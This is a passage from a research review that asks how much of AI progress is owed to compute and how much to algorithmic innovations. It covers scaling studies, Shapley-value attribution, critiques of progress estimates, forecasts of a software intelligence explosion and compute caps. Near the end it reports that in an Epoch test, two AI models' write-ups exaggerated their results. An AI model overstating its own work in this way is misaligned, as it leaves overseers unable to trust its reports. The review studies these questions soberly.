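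A model with 1.3 billion parameters was large enough to show the gain. The longer runs also used better data, and Allen-Zhu can't say whether the additional tokens or the better data made the difference. The gain doesn't clearly grow with model size. The estimated saving of 25% for the smallest model could be from 21% to 46% if the target accuracy shifts by one point.

A token saving of 28% means the ordinary model needs about 1.4 times as many tokens. This ratio can overstate the compute saving, because a developer with more compute could enlarge the model instead of training the same one for longer. Interpolating between the ordinary models' benchmark averages gives a gain of about 1.2 at 1.3 billion parameters and 1.4 at 3 billion. Canon layers also slow each training step by 2% to 3% with optimized software and about 13% without it.

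Canon layers therefore seem to be a modest efficiency multiplier. They weaken the argument that later designs added little, because ten undetected gains of 1.2x would combine to about 6x if they didn't overlap. But they don't support the idea that newer designs keep large runs feasible, because the ordinary transformers trained without trouble at every size and only scored lower.

### Designs that change with scale

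Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested many more changes, 19 in all (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline), on models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens. They trained the baseline three times to measure the noise, and its average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes scored at least two standard deviations above the baseline. Only two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and both improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

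One of these two, HybridNorm, normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward network. When Zhao and colleagues trained it with 3 billion parameters, it diverged in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A design can look good at one size and fail at a slightly larger one, much as Patel and Han suggest, but here the newer design failed and the established one trained normally. The team used the same learning rate for every change, so better tuning might stop HybridNorm from diverging.

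The study gives another reason for caution about small comparisons, particularly those that measure only loss. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, offsetting that increase in loss would take about 1.6 times the compute.

Some designs gain more at larger scale without making training more feasible. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tuned each design separately and fitted its scaling law. The best results came from *model growth*, which makes a network deeper partway through training. Its gain over a standard transformer was 1.55 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and 1.8 at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and they project 2.7 at $10^{25}$. Extrapolating the trend down to $10^{17}$ FLOPs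 gives a gain of only about 1.0 to 1.1, which a typical small experiment would miss.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model this way, and it matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. Model growth accounts for a factor of about 1.8 in that saving, which leaves a factor of roughly 11 for better data and everything else that changed after 2020. This fits Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than model design, though the compute here was about 100 times their largest budget.

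### What would separate the explanations?

The most direct test would train models with the GPT-2 and OLMo 2 recipes on the same text and software, tuning each recipe separately, at increasing chip-hour budgets to see whether the older recipe stops improving. GPT-3 has already shown that the older design works at $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, so the test would need larger runs, which are expensive. Allen-Zhu puts the cost of an 8-billion-parameter run, about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, at roughly \$100,000. At the same price, a single run of $10^{25}$ FLOPs would cost about \$20 million, and tuning would require several.

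Testing a large modern model with one component removed takes less compute. Allen-Zhu did this with query-key normalization and z-loss, two stability techniques in the OLMo 2 recipe. He used both in the 1.3- and 3-billion-parameter models but left them out of the 8-billion-parameter models, which still trained stably on a trillion tokens. In preliminary runs at that size, adding query-key normalization didn't improve benchmark scores. So neither technique was necessary for that network at about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, although both may still be needed at higher learning rates, in other designs or in the far larger runs that Patel and Han have in mind.

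## How should credit be divided between compute and the innovations that made it usable?

Suppose a new network design lets a developer use a thousand times as much compute, and the model improves greatly as a result. The improvement needed both the design and the compute, so no measurement can show what share of the credit each deserves. Innovations that make compute more efficient don't raise this problem. Most published estimates avoid the problem by crediting compute with everything the extra operations achieved, which leaves little credit for the innovations that made those operations useful.

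### Why the order of changes matters

In the simple ceiling model, effective compute is $E = m \times \min(C, K)$, where $m$ is the efficiency multiplier, $C$ is the available compute and $K$ is the usable-compute ceiling. Suppose $C$ rises from $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, $K$ rises from $10^{19}$ to $10^{23}$, and $m$ rises from 1 to 3. Effective compute then grows from $10^{19}$ to $3 \times 10^{22}$, a factor of 3,000.

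A natural way to divide the credit is to make the changes one at a time and record how much each one adds. There are six possible orders:

| Order of changes | Gain from the multiplier | Gain from compute | Gain from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, compute, ceiling | 3 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Multiplier, ceiling, compute | 3 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Compute, multiplier, ceiling | 3 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Compute, ceiling, multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1,000 |
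| Ceiling, multiplier, compute | 3 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ceiling, compute, multiplier | 3 | 1,000 | 1 |

The multiplier gets credit for a factor of 3 whatever the order of the changes, because it triples the result of the rest of the formula. The remaining factor of 1,000 goes entirely to whichever of compute and the ceiling changes last, because raising either one without the other has no effect.

Kaiming He and colleagues' 2015 experiment with residual connections shows nearly the same pattern in real data. Going from 18 to 34 layers doubled the compute per image. Together, the extra layers and the residual connections cut the error on ImageNet by 2.91 percentage points, from 27.94% to 25.03%. Adding the layers first raises the error by 0.60 points, and adding the residual connections then lowers it by 3.51. Adding the residual connections first lowers the error by only 0.06 points, and adding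 the layers then lowers it by 2.85.

### Averaging over the orders

The *Shapley value*, from the mathematical theory of cooperation, gives each factor its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of factors, $P_i$ is the set of changes that come before change $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the result with those changes in place. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so $v$ in this example is the logarithm of effective compute.

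Compute gets credit for the whole factor of 1,000 in three of the six orders and for nothing in the other three, so its average credit is half the logarithm of 1,000, or a factor of about 32. The ceiling also gets about 32 and the multiplier gets 3, and the three factors multiply to 3,000. As shares of the logarithm of 3,000, compute and the ceiling get 43% each and the multiplier gets 14%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided credit for improvements in image recognition since AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They credited better algorithms with 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer residual network, and more compute with 35%. For the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large image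 transformer, they credited algorithms and compute with about 44% each and additional data with 12%. They note that Shapley values are the only method that meets certain reasonable requirements, such as giving equal shares to factors that play equal roles.

### Is the even split a finding or a convention?

In Kaiming He and colleagues' experiment, the Shapley value credits the residual connections with about 1.8 points of improvement and the extra layers with 1.1. It averages each change's contribution over the two orders in which the changes could be added. The four error rates used in the calculation were measured, but averaging the orders is a convention, because the experiment gives no reason to prefer either order or to weight them equally.

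The split depends on where the original ceiling was. If it had been $10^{20}$ FLOPs in the example instead of $10^{19}$, extra compute could have raised performance somewhat even without an enabling innovation. Compute's share would then be a factor of 100 and the ceiling's a factor of 10. For most older methods, nobody has measured the original ceiling.

The split also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. If raising the ceiling took two innovations, each useless without the other, then compute is one of three essential factors and gets a third of the logarithm, a factor of 10. Counting the five conditions for scaling (objective, data, architecture, optimizer and engineering) as separate causes would reduce compute's share to a sixth, or a factor of 3.2, though the history is the same. *Who's responsible?* (2019) points out a similar problem with using Shapley values to rate training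 examples. If only the examples are listed as factors, they get all the credit for a model's performance and the learning algorithm gets none.

Even the multiplier's share depends on the choice of scale. It rises from 14% of the gain to 22% if the analyst averages effective compute itself instead of its logarithm, because tripling a large amount adds more than tripling a small one.

The narrower question of what was holding progress back at a particular time does have a factual answer. In a comment quoted by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalls that around 2011 the field lacked ideas more than machines. If someone had offered him a computer ten times bigger, he says, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for". After GPT-3, he would have known exactly what to do with one. This is one researcher's memory, but it is a good example of a limit on usable compute. More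 compute would have added little in 2011 but a great deal in 2020, because other innovations had arrived in between.

### How Ho and colleagues attribute progress

The best-known division of credit for language models comes from Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 models had all the information they needed: loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They then fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily with time:

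$$L = \frac{A}{(Ne^{r_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(De^{r_D t})^{\beta}}$$

As before, $N$ and $D$ are parameters and training tokens. The variable $t$ is the publication date in years since a reference date, and $r_N$ and $r_D$ are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective. Most versions leave out the irreducible loss, which was hard to estimate from the available results. Adding the exponentials to an ordinary scaling law means that each year lowers the loss as much as a fixed percentage increase in parameters and data would. For example, effective data doubles every $(\ln 2)/r_D$ years, or about every eight months if $r_D$ is 1.

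Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of this formula by testing how well each predicted models left out of the fit. They estimated that compute requirements halved about every eight months. The published version of the paper gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months for this estimate, much wider than the first version's.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. Over the same period, the compute used in training grew about a million-fold. The two multiply to 22 billion, and compute accounts for 58% of the logarithm. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the improvement between particular pairs of models. From these they concluded that 60% to 95% of the improvement came from scaling and 5% to 40% from algorithms. These are some of the shares from the published version, which describes them as illustrative:

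| Step | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |

The step from the LSTM to the transformer was a change of architecture, yet 83% of the credit goes to the transformer's larger number of parameters. The formula behind this table has no term for architecture and accounts for better methods only through the publication date, which differs by just two years between these models. If the transformer's design made the larger model worth training, the 83% includes that contribution.

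In a fit of this kind, enabling innovations generally look like growth in compute. In the example from the start of this section, the early models used $10^{19}$ FLOPs, and the later ones used $10^{22}$ and did three times better per FLOP than the old scaling law predicts. An analyst would credit compute with a factor of 1,000 and algorithms with a factor of 3. Compute would then get 86% of the credit on a log scale, and raising the ceiling would get none. A run that used the old method with $10^{22}$ FLOPs would expose the mistake, but developers have little reason to pay for a large run they expect to fail.

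Shapley values can't fix this, because they require a loss for every combination of factors, including a recurrent network from 2012 with GPT-3's parameters and data. Nobody trained such a network, so its loss has to come from the formula, which assumes that every architecture keeps improving smoothly with scale. Compute therefore gets credit even when it is increased before the architecture changes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they applied a scaling law for transformers to other architectures. Their range of 60% to 95% is best read as compute's share assuming the older methods could have used all of that compute.

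Researchers in other fields have tested the missing combinations directly. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that hardware and software contributed about equally. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offered a prize of \$1,000 to \$10,000 for a convincing experiment on chess programs. A similar swap for language models would mean training an LSTM with as much compute as a current frontier model uses.

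### The same models measured against different baselines

A measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but whose training compute grows about fourfold per year.

These models improve by about 63% per year when measured against LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. That compounds to about 19-fold over six years. Measured against dense transformers, which have no mixture of experts, the same models have a constant twofold gain, so they improve by 0% per year. Both figures are correct under Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions. The design is identical from one year to the next, so the 63% doesn't mean that next year's design will need less compute than this year's.

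In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the logarithm of the total gain to two changes whose value depends on scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule. They conclude that growth in compute, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of what other researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. This conclusion relies on the same long extrapolation from small LSTMs as their estimate of the transformer's gain.

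The choice of performance target has a similar effect. Some studies pick a fixed level of accuracy and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated rate can vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Algorithms seem to matter little when the target is easy enough for an old network to reach with modestly more compute, but they get nearly all the credit when the target is so hard that the old network might never reach it.

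### Can the data separate better methods from more compute?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that Ho and colleagues' result is mostly an artifact of their method. Suppose the transformer is $N$ times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody improves any algorithm in between. Byrnes argues that the method would still show an extra 10-fold algorithmic gain over those seven years, or about 39% per year (Byrnes gives 50%), all of it from the single switch to the transformer in 2018.

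A commenter on the post doubts that the method would make this mistake. Ho and colleagues' data includes many models from after 2018, trained at different dates and with different amounts of compute. If algorithms had stopped improving, a later model would do no better than an earlier one with the same compute, and the fit should show no progress. The commenter adds that the results are very noisy because dates and compute are strongly correlated in the data.

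The correlation matters because of how the fit works. Suppose that loss follows $aC^{-b}e^{-gY}$, where $g$ is the yearly effect of better methods, and that compute grows at an exact rate, $C = C_0e^{kY}$. Substituting gives

$$L = aC_0^{-b}\,e^{-(bk+g)Y}$$

The data then determine only the sum $bk + g$. A large effect of compute with no algorithmic progress fits the data exactly as well as a small effect of compute with rapid algorithmic progress. Separating the two effects requires data from models that depart from the trend, such as small models trained recently.

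Ho and colleagues do have such models, and they list the correlation as a limitation. They also tried three formulas that allow for different scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time. These predicted the left-out models about as well as the main formula did. The commenter is right that the data could separate the two explanations in principle, but this dataset isn't good enough to distinguish a steady stream of new algorithms from a few whose advantage grows with compute.

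Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different objection. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that every lab has equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some labs are ahead, and they choose how much data and compute to use partly on the basis of how good their algorithms are. Whitfill simplifies the formula to its data term and adds $\epsilon$, the amount by which a lab's algorithms are better than the average for that year:

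$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta\,(\ln D + r_D t + \epsilon)$$

The rate of algorithmic progress is $r_D$. A fit finds it by taking the yearly fall in $\ln L$ at a constant $D$, which is $\beta r_D$, and dividing it by the estimate of $\beta$. Since $\epsilon$ doesn't appear in the dataset, the fit has to attribute its effect to something else:

- If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the fit credits data with the effect of the algorithms. The estimate of $\beta$ is then too high and the rate of progress too low. This could happen because the strongest labs tend to be good at both.
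- If labs with better algorithms use less data, the estimate of $\beta$ is too low and the rate of progress too high. A lab with a lead in algorithms might do this because it can release the best model without a huge training run.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated data using the real dates and dataset sizes, with true progress of 45% per year. When the correlation between $\epsilon$ and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, the fit gave 16.5% per year, and when it was −0.5, the fit gave 93%. Whitfill warns that these figures depend heavily on how much labs are assumed to differ.

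Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. According to Whitfill, experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a $\beta$ of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means that Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of about nine, or seven using the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Anson Ho nevertheless wrote in the 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the critique is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

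Enabling innovations would tend to bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In 2018, a lab that had adopted the transformer had a more efficient method than a lab that still used LSTMs, and it could also use more chips. If such labs trained on more data for that reason, the fit would attribute some of the transformer's effect to data and understate algorithmic progress. The overall direction of the bias is therefore uncertain. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding events that changed how much compute labs had without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

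### Three ways to report credit

An analyst can report credit per FLOP, by asking what would have happened without each change, or as joint credit that remains undivided. The three methods give different results for the example from the start of this section:

| Method | Multiplier | Compute | Ceiling | Product of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per FLOP used | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Removing one change at a time | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
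| Joint credit | 3 | 1,000, shared with the ceiling | 1,000, shared with compute | 3,000 |

Credit per FLOP is the easiest to measure, and both Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues report it. It is useful to a developer who wants to know how much less compute a new method needs for a given result, but it doesn't count any increase in the amount of compute that can be used.

Removing one change at a time shows how much depended on each innovation, but the resulting credits can't be combined. In the example, compute and the ceiling each get credit for the whole factor of 1,000, so the credits multiply to a thousand times the actual gain. The credit an innovation gets also depends on what would have replaced it. Without the transformer, developers in 2018 would have had to use recurrent networks that needed many times as much compute. The parallel LSTMs of 2025 would have been a far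 better substitute, since they matched transformers at 7 billion parameters.

Forethought applied this method to compute, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold. About half of the algorithmic gain, on a logarithmic scale, therefore depended on using more compute. These figures cover gains that grow with scale, so they exclude the effect of raising a ceiling.

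Joint credit describes enabling innovations most accurately. The multiplier gets credit for a factor of 3, and compute and the higher ceiling jointly get credit for the other factor of 1,000. This doesn't give the single percentage that people often want, but an estimate of the old ceiling can narrow the shared part. If the old ceiling was $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the first tenfold increase in compute needed no enabling innovation, so only the remaining factor of 100 is shared.

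The serial limit on LSTMs gives a rough real example. By the earlier estimate, an LSTM trained with data parallelism alone could use about $(1\text{–}5) \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs in 100 days on H100-class chips. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOPs uses 200 to 1,000 times more, and compute and parallel training over the sequence would share credit only for that last factor. Below the limit, an LSTM could have used extra compute without parallel training over the sequence, although it would have gained less than a transformer.

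## What follows for forecasts and for limits on compute?

Forecasts of AI progress often treat compute and better methods as separate sources of growth. If the largest gains from better methods appear only at large scale, slower growth in compute also slows the progress that forecasters attribute to methods. This affects predictions about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips and what a legal cap on compute would achieve.

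### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose training compute grows fivefold per year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold per year, so effective compute grows 15-fold per year. If training compute stops growing, a forecaster who treats the two sources of growth as separate would expect effective compute to keep growing threefold per year. But if half of the progress in methods, on a logarithmic scale, comes from running existing methods at larger scale, effective compute would grow only about 1.7-fold per year.

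Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast at constant training compute. The essay applies this to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do research that improves AI systems, and this cycle speeds up even though the number of chips barely changes.

Whether the cycle speeds up depends on a parameter $r$, the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far makes software $2^r$ times as efficient, then efficiency $S$ grows with cumulative research $R$ as $S \propto R^r$. In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research, and the rate at which they work is proportional to $S$. The growth rate of $R$ is then

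$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^{\,r-1}$$

Research accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With $r = 1.5$, each doubling of cumulative research takes about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. If constant compute halves $r$ to 0.75, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long. Forethought concludes that the slowdown from constant compute could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

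From their measurements, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to two changes whose value grows with compute, which suggests the same conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* instead argues from history that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find more of them.

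Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but this figure is hard to reproduce. If the transformer gave a factor of 50 and the three compute-independent advances together gave 3.5, the transformer's share on a logarithmic scale would be 76%. In addition, nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

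### Benefiting from an innovation and discovering it

An innovation can require a lot of compute because developers need a large training run to benefit from it, or because researchers need large experiments to find out that it works. Canon layers save a modest amount of compute even in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but Allen-Zhu needed runs of a trillion tokens to see the gain clearly. Some innovations require a lot of compute for both reasons. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became important for models the size of GPT-4.

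Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI takeoff could be, disputes the need for large experiments. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are at the frontier of scale. Josephson replies that leading companies now consider an experiment on hundreds of H100s small compared with a frontier run, even though it costs far more than most independent researchers can afford.

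Perfect extrapolation might help a developer discover a method that needs more compute than the developer has, but it wouldn't let the developer benefit from that method. However, a company that freezes its compute at today's frontier would still get the full benefit of any new method that works at that scale. It would lose only the extra gains that existing and new methods would have brought in larger runs. It would also have to divide the same chips between experiments and training, and a full-scale test takes as much compute as the training run it informs.

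Ho thinks the net effect is unclear because existing estimates of $r$ contain two errors that work in opposite directions. They ignore the contribution of growing training compute, which makes $r$ too high. They also assume that software progress is threefold per year, which makes $r$ too low if Ho's best guess of tenfold is right. That guess includes better data and the later stages of training, and its 80% interval is 2 to 50.

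A rough calculation suggests these errors could nearly cancel. If $r$ is proportional to the logarithm of yearly progress, changing the rate from 3 to 10 multiplies $r$ by about 2.1. (Ho expects a larger, several-fold increase.) An estimate of 1.2 would become 2.5, and halving it for constant compute would bring it back to about 1.3. The same calculation gives 0.4 and 2.1 at the ends of Ho's interval, so either outcome is possible. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before studying the question but doesn't rule it out.

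Better data might offer a way around the limit. Ho points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once AI exceeds human experts, because developers can then no longer copy what people know. AI systems would have to produce better examples by thinking for longer, which uses some of the same scarce compute. Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but not to prevent it.

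### What would a cap on compute block?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining. All of them went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, or into the earlier models on which these two were based. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper, estimated the compute for every model trained in it and added up the results. Barnett also recorded the peak speed of the hardware, where the paper reported it. Some examples, with that speed converted to H100 chips:

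| Innovation | FLOPs used in the original paper | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.08 |
| Rotary embeddings | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50 |
| Combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism | Negligible | about 480 |
| Chinchilla rule | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | Not reported |
| Predicting several tokens at once | $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ | Not reported |

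Barnett then found that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. In the catalogue, 18 of the 36 took less than $10^{21}$ FLOPs and 29 took less than $10^{23}$. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

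The count may overstate what a cap would block, because researchers working under one would presumably use their compute more carefully. It may also understate it, because it leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret. The hardware result is less certain than the result for FLOPs because 13 innovations have no hardware figure. Most of these needed a lot of compute, with 12 taking at least $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs each.

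A cap on hardware and a cap on total FLOPs would also affect different innovations. Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no FLOPs, mostly because they perform the same calculations more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Many of these still needed a large cluster. A cap of eight H100s would rule out at least seven of the nine techniques for spreading training over many chips, which are among the clearest enabling innovations. A cap on total FLOPs would leave most of these techniques available, although developers limited to small runs would have little use for them.

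Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress by making the major compute-dependent advances harder to find and validate. The transformer fits this view poorly. It took the fourth least compute of the 27 innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, and eight H100s running at 40% of their peak could repeat all the training in the original paper in under four hours.

Developers under a cap could nevertheless miss much of the transformer's benefit. In Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines, the transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. A developer limited to $10^{21}$ FLOPs instead of $10^{23}$ would have a hundredth of the compute and about a sixth of the efficiency gain, if the trend holds that far beyond the experiments. Even if Barnett is right that researchers would keep finding innovations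 under a cap, the cap could still prevent them from getting the largest gains.

Discovery is also taking more compute. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOPs used grew 2.5-fold per year, while hardware capacity across the catalogue grew 2.1-fold per year. Cheaper chips account for only about 1.3-fold per year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take $10^{24}$ FLOPs and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress by that point, even though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used for frontier models in 2025.

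### Has AI assistance sped up research?

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team found scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

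*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. But training compute that grows at a steady rate can contribute to progress without accelerating it, so the study can't show how fast Anthropic would improve with constant compute.

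It also leaves open how much depended on compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With constant research compute, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor, whether from people or AI. If compute and labor both double, so does the rate, and labor accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives AI a 44% share. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and sees this as a reason to regulate research compute. However, the growth in research compute in this argument is inferred from Anthropic's incentives. Barnett's catalogue can't show whether limiting research compute would work, because it omits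 the failed experiments that use much of a company's research compute.

Another explanation gives AI assistance little or no role. Responding to METR in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts started in 2024 and still in use, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. METR also thinks that causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

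METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence against the idea that compute limits software progress, but outsiders can't assess it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The cause of the acceleration also matters for policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress, which applies only if the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to growth in compute or other inputs.

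### Can AI invent a training method on a fixed budget?

A controlled test by Epoch AI comes closer to research with fixed compute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for the later stages of training. Their results had to match those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that invention or had internet access.

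Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% at equal training time and excluding gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results, so people had to check everything.

Compute probably wasn't the main obstacle. Even at 10% of peak performance, 3,000 GPU-hours on H100-class chips would provide about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, more than the original papers used for half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

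The result covers two models on one problem at one point in time, and Owen and Bye expect fast progress. The test also used a method whose benefit could be measured on a small compute budget, so passing it would have shown that a model can do research with limited compute, but not that it can recognize an innovation whose gain appears only in much larger runs.
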